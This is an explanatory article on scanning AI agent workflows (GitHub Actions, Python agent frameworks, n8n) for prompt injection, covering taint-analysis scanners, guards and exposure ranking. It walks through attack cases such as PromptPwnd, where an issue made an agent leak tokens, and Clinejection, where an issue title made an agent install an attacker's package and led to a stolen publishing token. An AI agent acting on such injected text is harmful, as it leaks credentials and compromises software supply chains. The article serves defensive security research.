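# Scanning AI agent workflows for injection attacks: from the workflow definition to attacks confirmed in live runs

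## What a scan of an agent workflow has to establish

An agent workflow is a defined sequence of steps where at least one step is a language model that can call tools (run a command, edit a file, post a comment) or whose output drives later steps. Software teams use these workflows to sort bug reports, review code and draft release notes. Much of what the model reads comes from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible, where an outsider writes text that the model treats as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads as part of its job, such as a bug report or a web page. A scanner for injection attacks searches a workflow for places where this could happen and tests which of them lead to harm.

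### An issue-labelling workflow

The public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is in the GitHub repository openai/codex. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a titled post that reports a bug or requests a feature. The workflow file issue-labeler.yml sorts these issues. It runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which starts a workflow when a given event occurs and divides the work into jobs, each made of steps. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a simplified version of this file as the motivating example in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*.

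When someone opens an issue, the first job starts the Codex agent with a prompt. Most of the prompt consists of the repository maintainers' instructions to choose labels for the issue and return them in JSON. GitHub inserts the issue's title and body into the same prompt. The agent's last message becomes the job's output. A second job uses a short script to extract the list of labels from that output, then runs a GitHub command that adds each label to the issue.

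A stranger's text can influence the workflow by two routes, which Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script. In the first, the text appears alongside the maintainers' instructions and may change what the agent does with its tools. In the second, the text influences the agent's answer, and a script with permission to edit issues then acts on that answer.

An attack through the second route would probably do little harm in practice. A third-party mirror has an undated copy of the full file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, which includes several restrictions that the simplified version leaves out. The agent's job can only read the repository, and only the second job can write to issues. An output schema restricts the agent's answer to a list of text strings. The script takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, so the labels are added to the outsider's own issue.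 Wrong labels there are a nuisance, and do more harm only if some other process relies on them.

The first route is harder to bound. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the building block that runs the agent, warns that Codex has broad access on GitHub's machines unless the workflow restricts it. The labelling workflow leaves the safety setting at its default, which removes administrator rights before the agent starts and so protects secrets in memory. We can't tell from the file alone whether the agent can still reach anything valuable. Wang and colleagues reported the workflow to OpenAI and list the outcome as "Acknowledged". Maintainers responded on 26 cases and accepted or fixed 24 of them.

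### Sources, sinks and guards

In security analysis, a source is a place where an outsider's text enters the workflow, here the issue's title and body. A sink is a place where that text's influence can do harm. The labelling workflow has two sinks, the agent's prompt and the command that changes labels. A guard is an enforced check that blocks a path from a source to a sink.

By default, only people with write access to the repository can start the Codex action, though a setting called allow-users can admit others. The labelling workflow sets allow-users to a wildcard that admits everyone. This makes sense for a tool that sorts strangers' bug reports, but it removes the restriction. Many other actions (GitHub's word for these reusable building blocks) have no such restriction. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions identified as AI-assisted through the marketplace or a keyword search,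 and only 21 offered an explicit check on who was calling.

Text in a prompt does not count as a guard. The full labelling file names the permitted labels in the prompt, but its schema accepts any string and its script never compares the answer with the list, so the model can return a label outside the list and neither check will reject it. A script that discarded every unlisted label would be a guard. A line telling the agent to ignore injection attempts is not a guard either, because the model reads it in the same input as the attack.

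Everything so far comes from static analysis, which means reading the workflow definition: the configuration, code, prompts, tool declarations and permissions that specify the workflow. This takes little time or money. TaintAWI, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built to follow untrusted text through workflow files, scanned 13,392 workflows in a little over twelve minutes. Dynamic analysis means running the workflow and observing it. This takes far more work and money, because someone has to build a working copy and pay for the model calls, but only a run can show whether the model follows an outsider's injected instructions.

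### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, the attacker is an external GitHub user or a low-privilege contributor who can open issues, post comments or submit pull requests (proposed code changes), depending on what the workflow responds to. The attacker cannot change the workflow files or the repository's settings, protected branches or secrets (stored passwords and access keys). The threat model also assumes that nobody has broken into GitHub, the machines that run the jobs, the language model provider or a maintainer's account.

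Sandboxes and tool restrictions are assumed to work, so an attacker can make the agent do only what the workflow allows. If the agent can only read files, for example, the attacker can use it only to read files. The same sentence in an issue may therefore cause serious damage in one repository but none in another.

### PromptPwnd and Clinejection

Two disclosures prompted much of the work on scanning these workflows. The security company Aikido published the first, and *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported it on 4 December 2025. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) shows how an issue with hidden instructions led the agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository to copy access tokens into the text of the issue. The test ran on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days. Aikido, which sells a scanner, counts at least five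 Fortune 500 companies among those affected, but adds that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths.

The second disclosure concerned Cline, an open-source coding tool. Its maintainers had added an agent that answered new issues, and it had shell access and could be triggered by any GitHub user. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) showed that an issue title could make the agent install a package of the attacker's choosing, and that the attacker could then obtain the credentials for publishing Cline itself. Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and went public on 9 February after getting no answer. On 17 February, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool using a token that Cline had failed to revoke. That version stayed up for about eight hours, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

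### Why ordinary code scanners fall short

Conventional scanners for injection flaws work well when the harmful value has to be code. In a script injection, the attacker's value needs the right character, such as a quotation mark or semicolon, to break out of its place in a command. A scanner can trace the value to where a program would execute it and check whether anything neutralised such characters on the way.

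A prompt injection can be a polite English sentence. The Gemini CLI workflow passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, a standard precaution that stops the shell from running them as commands. Daelman points out that this did not protect against prompt injection, because the model still received the attacker's words.

The model's output can look just as harmless. Wang and colleagues describe an official example workflow for Google's agent in which the model returned issue numbers and the labels to apply to them. The workflow checked the labels but not whether each number belonged to an issue in the batch under review, so an injection in one issue could change the labels on someone else's. A filter for suspicious characters would not have caught the damaging output, because it was a valid issue number.

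A scanner can read an ordinary function's code to work out which inputs affect which outputs, but a language model has no such rules to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current defences try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with authority that an outsider can trick it into misusing. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the industry group OWASP gives the same diagnosis in its 2026 review of agent security and maps prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agentic risk.

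When a static scanner traces text into a model, it can either stop there or assume that any input may affect any output. Wang and colleagues measured how much a scanner misses if it stops. They gave two general scanners for GitHub workflows, Argus and CodeQL, a list of the places where text enters an agent's prompt. Of 496 weaknesses, Argus found 66 and CodeQL 76. Neither traced a path through an agent's answer into a later script, although 419 of the weaknesses had such a path. The comparison shows which paths these scanners miss, but it favors TaintAWI, because the 496 weaknesses are its own findings and the other two scanners were never given the rule for following an answer onward.

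A scanner that assumes all injected text gets through will also report paths along which no attack succeeds, because the model ignores the text or a later step rejects the result.

### Four claims a scanner can make

A line in a scanner's output can mean four quite different things, and each needs evidence that the weaker ones do not.

The weakest claim a scan can make is that a dangerous operation exists. The workflow definition alone proves this. For example, the labelling workflow contains a command that edits issues, and Cline's workflow gave its agent a shell. This is worth knowing, but nearly every useful agent workflow can change something, so most of the dangerous operations a scan lists will be intended features.

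A scanner must also establish that untrusted text can reach the operation. This requires an unbroken chain from source to sink, a trigger that an outsider can set off, and a check that no guard blocks the chain. Wang and colleagues found a chain from source to sink in 881 workflows, but an effective guard blocked it in 362. They reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and called 496 "confirmed" after judging them exploitable under their threat model. This careful manual review is good evidence that the text can arrive, but weaker evidence that an attack would succeed. They acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit because a secret is missing, the workflow fails when it runs, or a third-party action behaves in undocumented ways.

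Confirming that an attack works requires a test run, in which someone sends an actual attack through a working copy of the workflow and observes the harmful effect. adnanthekhan did this for Cline in a mirror of the repository, using his own key for the model and changing the workflow only slightly to get more detailed logs. The agent ran the planted command in every attempt, though he does not say how many attempts he made. No honest bug report would lead the agent to install a package from an odd address, so that effect can be attributed to the injected text. The labelling workflow is less clear-cut. If an injected issue asks for the label "safety-check" and receives it, the agent may have picked that label on the merits. Ruling this out requires a clean run with the same issue minus the injected text. Without that comparison, the tester risks a false confirmation, which means marking a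 candidate attack as working although the injected text did not cause the effect, or could not cause it in the real deployment.

The strongest claim is that the attack would work in the real deployment. This also requires evidence that the test copy has the same model, permissions and settings as the original, and secrets that give equivalent access. Even an accurate copy can go out of date. The labelling workflow doesn't specify a model and uses the latest code of the Codex action each time it runs, so a test from last month may have used a different agent.

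A test can also understate an attack. Cline's triage workflow could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it exposed directly was a key for the language model. Testing a copy of that workflow alone would have shown an attacker running commands on a disposable machine with little to steal. But the workflow shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly releases, so an attacker could plant files there for the nightly job to load. That job's credentials could also publish production releases, because the extension marketplaces tie publishing tokens to the publisher, and npm, the registry for the command-line tool, ties them to the package.

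Even after a real attack, it may be unclear how the attacker got in. adnanthekhan found signs in the logs that somebody had poisoned Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan, writing for Cline, describes what an attacker could have done by the same route. A scanner that stays within a contained copy will always have less evidence than they had, so its claim about the deployment remains an inference, and readers should be able to see what it is based on.

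### The order of the work

A scan starts by reading the workflow without running it, because this takes little effort and settles the two weaker claims for most workflows. Reading usually turns up more attack paths (chains from a source to a sink, with the conditions under which they work) than anyone has time to test, so the next step is to rank them by exposure, meaning how easily an outsider can reach a path and how much harm its sink allows. The highest-ranked paths become candidate attacks, each with a stated goal and a condition for success, and are listed in the attack inventory. The scanner then runs each candidate through a contained copy of the workflow, and a separate check, the verifier, determines whether the harmful effect occurred. Someone still has to judge whether the injected text caused the effect and whether the result would carry over to the deployment. The last step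 is to estimate what the scan missed, because the inventory doesn't include attacks that nobody thought to look for.

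## Reading the workflow definition and tracing untrusted text

A workflow definition partly shows where text goes, because each step has to name the data it uses. In taint analysis, a scanner marks ("taints") every value an outsider can write, follows the mark from step to step and reports each sink the mark reaches. Security researchers have long used this method on ordinary programs, but in an agent workflow the text also passes through a language model. Wang and colleagues gave TaintAWI five short rules for tracing taint through the model, which are simple enough to apply by hand to the issue-labelling workflow.

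### What each action does with the text it receives

A GitHub workflow file leaves out much of what happens when it runs, because most of the work is done by actions whose code is elsewhere. The labelling file puts text into an input called "prompt", but the file doesn't show that a model reads this input or that the action can run commands. TaintAWI therefore needs a specification of each action, with four entries, before it can read the workflows that use that action.

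| Entry | What it records | Codex action |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether the model can use tools or only return text | Can use tools |
| Prompt inputs | Inputs that the model reads as instructions | prompt, prompt-file |
| Derived outputs | Results written by the model that later steps can use | final-message, output-file |
| Access controls | Settings that limit who can start the action | allow-users, allow-bots |

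Wang and colleagues used a language model to fill in these entries for 1,033 actions, based on each action's metadata, documentation and source files. Two of the researchers checked 100 records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. They also reviewed the most widely used actions in full. The model was instructed to leave an entry empty if the evidence was uncertain, which can create unnoticed gaps. If a specification omits an action's prompt input, TaintAWI will not detect an outsider's text reaching the action's model through that input.

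Of the 1,033 actions, 301 do not use a language model, although almost the whole set came from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace. Another 572 make a plain model call that returns text, and 160 run an agent with tools. Only 292 of the actions could be part of an attack path. An agent needs only a prompt input, since it can do harm with its own tools. A plain model call also needs an output that later steps can use, because it cannot affect anything otherwise.

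Access controls are the rarest of the four entries; only 21 actions offer any. A few actions account for much of the use, so one wrong entry can distort a whole scan. Anthropic's Claude Code action alone appears in 5,212 workflows.

### From the file to a graph

GitHub workflows are written in YAML, a text format that uses indentation to show which items contain others. The effect of an outsider's text depends on where it appears in the file. It can determine whether a step runs if it appears in a condition, a model reads it if it appears in a prompt input, and it can become part of a command if it appears in a script. TaintAWI first converts the file into an intermediate representation, a set of objects that keeps these roles separate. The workflow object holds the trigger events, permissions, shared variables and job objects. Each job object holds its conditions, its outputs, the names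 of the jobs it waits for and its step objects. Each step object holds either an action with its inputs or a script with its environment variables.

In the simplified labelling workflow, the get-labels job calls the Codex action in one step and declares an output called "labels". The apply-labels job waits for get-labels to finish. Its one step has a script and two environment variables, ISSUE_NUMBER and LABELS.

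TaintAWI then joins the objects into a dependency graph. For a workflow W, Wang and colleagues write this as:

G_W = (V, E_cf, E_df, α)

V is the set of nodes, the places where a value is stored or something executes, such as an issue's title, a prompt input or a script. E_cf is the set of control-flow edges. An edge from u to v means that execution may move from u to v, as it does from get-labels to apply-labels. E_df is the set of data-flow edges, where an edge from u to v means that the value at u may end up in v. α stores details about each node, such as its job, step and location in the file.

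TaintAWI reads some data-flow edges directly from the workflow file, because GitHub has a fixed notation for inserting one value into another. Scripts take more work because TaintAWI has to follow values through variable assignments, environment reads, file writes, and the special file that a script uses to pass values to later steps. It also connects outputs to the steps and jobs that use them, including steps and jobs in other workflows that the file calls. It then looks up each action's specification and labels the matching nodes as prompt inputs or model outputs.

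### Five rules for following the text

The rules use a function τ, where τ(v) = ⊤ means node v is tainted. The notation u ⇝ v means a chain of data-flow edges leads from u to v. Src is the set of values an outsider can write. For a call to an action A, Prompt(A) is the set of its prompt inputs and Output(A) is the set of its model-written outputs. Snk_P2S is the set of later operations that can change something, such as a command that edits an issue.

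| Rule | Notation | Result in the labelling workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Source | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ | The issue's title and body are tainted |
| Flow | τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ | The Codex action's prompt is tainted |
| Agent | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A has tools → report prompt-to-agent | TaintAWI reports the path into the agent |
| Output | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ | The agent's final message is tainted |
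| Script | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w ∈ Snk_P2S → report prompt-to-script | TaintAWI reports the path into the label command |

Anything an outsider can write is tainted, and so is anything it flows into. Tainted text in the prompt of an agent with tools is enough for a finding, because the agent could act on it. Tainted text in any model's prompt also taints everything the model writes in that call. If that output then flows into an operation that changes the repository or another system, that is also a finding.

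In the labelling workflow, the first path takes the title and body straight into the prompt of an agent with tools, so the agent rule applies. The second path starts at the same prompt. The output rule taints the agent's final message, which becomes the output "labels" of the first job. The second job copies that output into the variable LABELS. Its script then extracts the individual labels and loops over them, passing each one to the command that edits the issue.

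ISSUE_NUMBER reaches the same command but is not tainted, because GitHub assigns the number. The script rule reports a command if any tainted value reaches it, so it treats the labelling workflow the same as Google's example workflow, in which the model also chose the issue number. A scanner that recorded which part of the command was tainted could distinguish the two.

### Treating every model output as tainted

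TaintAWI's central design choice is its output rule, which treats everything a model writes in a call as possibly affected by any tainted text in the prompt. The rule is this broad because no scanner can trace text through a model.

This rule catches influence that a search for copied text would miss, such as when a list of labels shares no words with the issue that produced it. It also covers plain model calls, which have no tools and can do harm only through their answers. GitHub's own action for such calls, ai-inference, appears in 393 of the 496 weaknesses that Wang and colleagues confirmed.

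One of GitHub's official workflow templates, summary.yml, used a model to summarise each new issue and then posted the summary as a comment. GitHub inserted the summary directly into a shell command, between single quotation marks. If the summary contained a single quotation mark, the shell could treat the text after it as a command. An outsider could therefore use a prompt injection to cause a script injection, even though the issue text never went directly into the script. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI reported still used the older version.

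The rule doesn't account for how much freedom the model has. If a workflow accepts only "bug" or "feature" as an answer, the answer is tainted just as a page of free text would be. The rule also treats the model as if it will always comply with injected instructions. The scanner's precision (the share of reported findings that are real) was 95.6%, but this figure doesn't measure either problem well because it comes from manual review under a threat model in which an attacker can steer the agent.

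The five rules also seem to have a gap in the other direction. They follow data-flow edges, so they cover a model's answer that becomes part of a command. But suppose a later step runs a fixed command only if the model answers "approve". The outsider can then influence whether the command runs, even though no tainted text enters it. As published, the rules do not appear to report this. A scanner could cover this case by tainting every step whose condition depends on a model's output, but it would also produce more false reports.

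If a scanner tests its findings later, it is better to report too many paths at this stage than too few. The scanner will probably never test a path it drops here, while an unnecessary path wastes some test runs.

### Which guards remove a path

After the rules produce a set of paths, TaintAWI checks whether an outsider could trigger each one. It looks at the trigger events, the conditions on jobs and steps, the permissions and the action's access settings. It removes a path if a condition admits only maintainers or if a maintainer has to approve the run.

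Neither path in the labelling workflow has a guard of this kind, because allow-users contains a wildcard. The second job has a condition, but it only checks that GitHub didn't skip the first job. A scanner that accepted any condition as a guard would wrongly mark this path as safe, so scanners have to work out what each condition tests.

The check made a large difference in the full study. Of the 881 workflows with these paths, 362 had guards that blocked them. In 306 of the 362, the only guard was a setting of the action itself. Another 27 relied only on a check in the workflow file, and 29 had both. Workflow authors rarely add their own guards, so the safety of their workflows depends heavily on what the action's developers built in. Wang and colleagues conclude that actions should restrict callers by default.

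Every guard in the published specification checks who can start the run or whether someone has approved it, and none checks the model's answer. So TaintAWI would probably still report the path even if the labelling script discarded every unlisted label. A reviewer would have to notice the check and judge whether it was strict enough.

Many of the vulnerable workflows relied on a prompt line telling the agent to ignore injected instructions, but TaintAWI does not count such a line as a guard. A scanner deletes any path it considers guarded, so a guard has to work no matter what the attacker writes. A prompt line might work against one issue and fail against the next, and only test runs can show how often it works. The scanner should keep the path and record the line as something the attack has to overcome.

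### How much each part contributes

Wang and colleagues repeated the scan with one part of TaintAWI switched off each time and counted how many of the 496 confirmed weaknesses it still found.

| Version | Reports | Confirmed weaknesses found | Prompt-to-agent | Prompt-to-script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scanner | 519 | 496 | 103 | 419 |
| Without the output rule | 117 | 103 | 103 | 0 |
| Without links across steps, jobs and workflows | 102 | 89 | 89 | 0 |
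| Without script analysis | 462 | 442 | 89 | 372 |
| Without the guard check | 881 | 496 | 103 | 419 |

(The last two columns overlap, because 26 workflows have both kinds of path.)

Without the output rule, the scanner misses every prompt-to-script path, since the rule exists to find them. Removing the links between steps has the same effect, because a model's answer has to pass from one step to another before a script can use it. Removing the links also makes the scanner miss 14 prompt-to-agent cases, presumably because an earlier step had handled the outsider's text before it reached the prompt.

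Script analysis accounts for 54 of the weaknesses. TaintAWI reads scripts only lightly, so it probably misses more paths of this kind in scripts that the file calls from elsewhere or in commands that a program assembles as it runs. The comparison covers only weaknesses that the full scanner found, so it doesn't show what share of all weaknesses TaintAWI catches.

### Workflows written as Python programs

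A GitHub workflow lists its steps in order, but many agent workflows are Python programs built on a framework such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. The program defines the tools and prompts, and the framework runs a loop in which a model reads its input, chooses a tool and reads the result. The order of steps therefore depends on the model.

Five members of the TaintAWI team built a scanner for these programs. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that has two agents. A research agent can search the web and hand its work to an operations agent, which can send email. The two share a stored conversation. No line of the program calls the email tool. The program only lists the tool when it creates the operations agent, and the framework calls it if the model outputs a request for it. A conventional scanner that looks for calls between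 functions would find no connection between the web search and the email.

Tools are also easy to overlook. In the OpenAI framework, a programmer can turn a function into a tool by adding a decorator, a short marker on the line above it. The function's code doesn't change, but a model can now call it and choose its arguments. LangGraph and CrewAI express similar things in different ways. One LangGraph command changes the shared data and selects the next step, so it belongs in both the data flow and the control flow. AgentFlow has hand-written descriptions of 143 such constructs across five frameworks, which serve the same purpose as TaintAWI's specifications of actions.

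From these it builds an agent dependency graph for a program P:

ADG_P = ⟨ACDG_P, ACFG_P, ADFG_P⟩

All three parts have the same nodes, which are the program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies (such as a rule that a person must approve an email). ACDG_P records which components belong together, for example that the operations agent has the email tool. ACFG_P records how control may pass from an agent to a tool or another agent, and whether there is a policy between them. ADFG_P records where information may go, with edges for prompts, tool arguments, tool results, messages between agents, and reads and writes of memory. If one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, the graph contains a path between them even if they never exchange a message.

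AgentFlow then searches for combinations of a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions:

- information from p can reach a
- control can pass from a to c
- a can supply the arguments of c

The first condition allows for several agents in a row, so AgentFlow can follow a prompt through a handover.

This search is too narrow for indirect injection because it starts only from prompts and instructions. In the two-agent program, a stranger's text would arrive in the web search results, after the program has already built its prompt. The graph has an edge for those results, so a scanner could add them to its starting points, but the published search does not. The search also makes no exception for approval policies. The email tool in the example requires approval every time, but control can still reach it through the approval step, so it meets the second condition as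 written. To count approval as a guard, a scanner would need an extra check, like the one in TaintAWI.

AgentFlow reported at least one risky path in 238 of 5,399 public Python projects, and 4,357 findings in total. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false reports, the path was valid but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the tool at the end. Some of these tools could only read files or databases, and a few were restricted calculators. Reading a file can still be harmful, depending on what it contains and where the agent can send it, so some of these reports might be worth rechecking in a real deployment.

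They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report from AgentFlow, and found nine risks it had missed. The causes included custom wrappers around commands, tools that the program attaches to the agent only at runtime, and custom code for coordinating several agents. All of these depart from the standard constructs that AgentFlow recognizes. A clean result from such a scanner therefore becomes less reliable the more a team has adapted its framework.

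### Starting from the model's answer

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the model's answer as the source and follows it through ordinary program code to functions that run commands, query databases, handle files or make network requests. It starts with a list of 97 ways to call a model. Programmers often wrap these calls in their own functions, so TaintP2X uses a language model to read the surrounding code and recognise the wrappers. It then searches forward from the model calls and backward from a list of 236 dangerous functions, and checks the places where the two searches meet.

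TaintP2X uses two further checks to reduce the number of reports. It drops a path if the prompt consists only of fixed text, on the grounds that no user can influence it. It also uses a language model to assess whether any code along the path that appears to clean or validate the answer would stop an attack. TaintAWI has no such check on the model's output.

In a test on 4,772 applications, the scanner without these checks produced 263 candidates, of which 95 were real. With both checks it produced 114, of which 78 were real. Precision rose from 36% to 68%, but the scanner found 17 fewer real candidates (the paper's own table lists only four as missed). This is a reasonable trade for a team that must review every report by hand. It is less suitable for a scanner with a live testing stage, because a real weakness dropped here never gets tested. Such a scanner could instead use the judgements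 about validation code to help decide which paths to test first.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities, while AgentFuzz, which has to run an application to test it, found seven. He and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the difficulty of setting up a working test environment automatically, and AgentFuzz could not analyse many of the cases at all. TaintP2X avoids this problem because it reads the code without running it.

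### Visual workflows

Neither Python scanner covers workflows that people draw on a screen. In n8n, an open-source automation tool, a user places boxes on a canvas and joins them with lines, and n8n can export the result as a JSON file. For *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) collected 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. They studied how people design these workflows, but their method also shows what a scanner would have to handle.

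The file already describes a graph, so much of the work that AgentFlow does is unnecessary. Some lines in the graph show which step runs next, while others attach a model, a tool or a memory store to an agent. Tang and colleagues keep the two kinds apart because a scanner that followed only the running order would miss the agent's tools, and one that treated every line as a step in that order would produce sequences that never occur.

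Some model calls are also hard to spot because a user can make them through a general-purpose box for web requests, where only the address reveals what the box does. Tang and colleagues compared these addresses with those of known model services, which could miss a private model at an unfamiliar address. They also left out connections that they could not resolve, which is sensible in a survey. A security scanner should keep unresolved connections as possible paths, because an attacker might use one of them.

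One of their examples is a workflow that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes. A model sorts each message into a category, which determines the prompt a second model call uses to draft a reply. The workflow then saves the draft in the original thread. Anyone who knows the address can send a message, and that message can influence both the draft directly and which branch the workflow takes. A scanner that followed only the message's text would miss the effect on the branch. The owner still has to send the draft, which is a safeguard if they read it first. Explicit approval steps were relatively uncommon across the collection.

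### What reading alone cannot show

All of these methods are weakest when an agent collects text for itself. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put only the issue number in the prompt, not the issue's body, and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the maintainers' instructions from the untrusted text, but the agent still reads that text. TaintAWI's published rules don't treat the issue number as tainted, so TaintAWI could miss a workflow that follows this advice even though an injection is still possible. TaintP2X could similarly miss an injection if it discards a path because the prompt is fixed, but the agent later reads web pages or documents.

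A scanner can reduce this problem by treating the results of certain tools as sources of untrusted text. This works for a tool that only reads public issues, but less well for an agent with a shell or a browser. What such an agent reads depends on the model's output during the run, so the scanner would have to assume that almost anything could reach the agent.

The definition also may not show what the model receives. The workflow or the agent's own software might shorten the outsider's text, remove some characters, or surround it with a warning that it is untrusted. These changes affect whether an attack can work and how an attacker would have to write it. *Comment and Control* (2026) presents JAW, a system that finds these changes by running the workflow. JAW marks the outsider's text at the start and records how it has changed by the time the agent sends its request to the model.

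Remote tools are another problem because their owners can change them without any change to the program that uses them. The two-agent program identifies its email tool by a label and a web address, and the tool's code is on someone else's server. The Codex action in the labelling workflow can change in the same way, so a specification that was correct last month may now omit a new input or output.

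Even a complete graph shows only that one thing could influence another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a planted search result leads an agent to call a different tool from the one it normally would. In another, an agent saves a document to memory and uses it in a report several days later, in a separate session. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence in the logs of completed runs. It compares the meaning of texts as well as their wording, tracks what entered memory, and tests whether the agent would still have made the same call without the suspicious text.

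On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had 92% precision and 94% recall (the share of real cases it found). Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of influence NeuroTaint looks for, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also needs detailed logs, including the model's intermediate reasoning, which not every deployment keeps.

A static scanner can at least record what it cannot determine. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Cui (2026) labels the connections in its graphs as things that "may" happen and marks details that depend on the deployment as unknown. For the labelling workflow, a useful record would include both paths, the missing caller restriction and the untainted issue number. It would also list what the file does not specify, such as which model runs and what else the agent can read or reach from GitHub's machine.

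## Ranking the paths by exposure

A scan can produce thousands of such records. Cui's scanner, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, in 67 public repositories of agent software. The scan took 51 minutes on a laptop. At ten minutes each, testing all of these operations live would take more than five months without a break.

AgentSecGraph found a dependency on a recognised source for 41.15% of the operations, meaning that, based on the code, a value from an agent or an outside party may influence them. It found a possible guard for 12.88%. Both figures depend on what the scanner can detect in the code, and Cui warns against reading them as vulnerability rates.

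Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was pending disclosure, and the other 20 had guards or usage limits that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities in the tests. This suggests that a team working through findings in no particular order could spend most of its time on behaviour that is already contained. The numbers don't give a rate for the whole collection, because five language models helped decide which candidates to inspect first.

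### What AgentSecGraph records about each operation

Cui illustrates the problem with three agent tools that contain the same command-running operation. In the first, the agent's input goes straight into the command. In the second, the code replaces the input with a fixed value before the command runs, so the input has no effect. In the third, the input reaches the command, but the code checks it against a list of permitted values. A scanner that looked only at sinks would rank all three equally. A sensible order would put the unguarded tool first, the tool with the list second (because the list may permit harmful values) and the tool with the fixed value last.

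To separate such cases, AgentSecGraph describes each operation o with seven kinds of evidence:

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩

| Symbol | Evidence | Result across the 23,866 operations |
|---|---|---|
| R | Whether the operation is relevant to an agent | Explicit signs of an agent framework for 3.14% |
| S | Where the input comes from | 41.15% |
| D | Whether that input may influence the operation | 41.15% |
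| T | Whether the input crosses from a less trusted place to a more trusted one | 41.15% |
| P | What privileges the operation has | None recovered |
| G | Possible guards | 12.88% |
| E | The type of outside effect | All, assigned from the type of operation |

This is less information than it appears, because S, D and T have identical counts, so Cui treats them as one measurement, and E follows from the type of operation. The missing privilege evidence matters most for ranking, because privileges largely determine how much harm a command can do.

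Gaps in the evidence can also distort a ranking. AgentSecGraph recovered a dependency for 84.14% of the operations that write files, but for only 11.28% of calls to external tools and 1.87% of browser operations. Cui attributes these differences to the analyser and the coding style of the projects, and says they don't show which operations are riskier. If a ranking treated "no dependency found" as "no dependency", browser paths would rank at the bottom because the scanner misses dependencies in that code.

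Guards have the same problem. In a separate check of nine cases, Cui had established that four had no guard, but the graph could not record this, so those four looked just like operations whose guard the scanner had missed. A ranking therefore needs at least three values for a guard: present, absent and unknown.

### What makes a path exposed

Exposure depends first on who can write to the source. Anyone on GitHub can reach the labelling workflow, while a comment field open only to project members has far fewer potential attackers. A web page that the agent may never visit ranks between the two.

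Some paths also need a person to act first, for example by approving a run. Cline's triage agent started as soon as someone opened an issue, so the attacker didn't need anyone else to act.

A guard reduces exposure only as far as it works, so where TaintAWI would remove a guarded path, a ranking can keep it and lower its estimated chance of success. This estimate should be cautious, because a guard can even help the attacker. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool with a list of commands that the agent could run without asking. An attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that a harmless command on the list delivered the attacker's code, and Cursor then approved the command automatically.

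Approval steps also vary in strength. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a method for scoring whole agents. AIRQ gives an agent up to three points for action controls such as approval, but at most one if a user can switch approval off in a single step or if an "always allow" button permanently exempts a type of command.

The harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions. AIRQ scores this potential damage, which it calls blast radius, on six factors. Code execution and network access count for 20% each, and file access, credentials, autonomous action and access to deployment systems count for 15% each. A reviewer gives each factor 0 to 4 points based on conditions that are mostly visible in the configuration. For network access, 0 means no access, 1 means access limited to permitted addresses, and 4 means unrestricted access with no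 protection against requests to internal systems. A scanner could use the same scales to score individual paths.

Whether anyone can undo the action also matters. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, contrast a refund or a submitted payment, which is final within milliseconds, with a code change, which a developer can revert in minutes or hours. They judged that 38 of the 100 agents they scored complete irreversible actions before monitoring could plausibly respond.

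An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way to get it out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that a tool can leak data by making a web request, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. A public comment can also leak data, as when the agent in the PromptPwnd test copied tokens into an issue. Vendors have usually fixed such attacks by closing the way out, according to Willison. A path with no way out can still do damage, but it probably ranks lower as a data-theft risk.

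### Yes-or-no rules

The simplest way to combine these factors is to check for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can get an agent with all three to find private data and send it out. Willison doesn't think filters solve this, because one that catches 95% of attacks would still be inadequate by the standards of web security.

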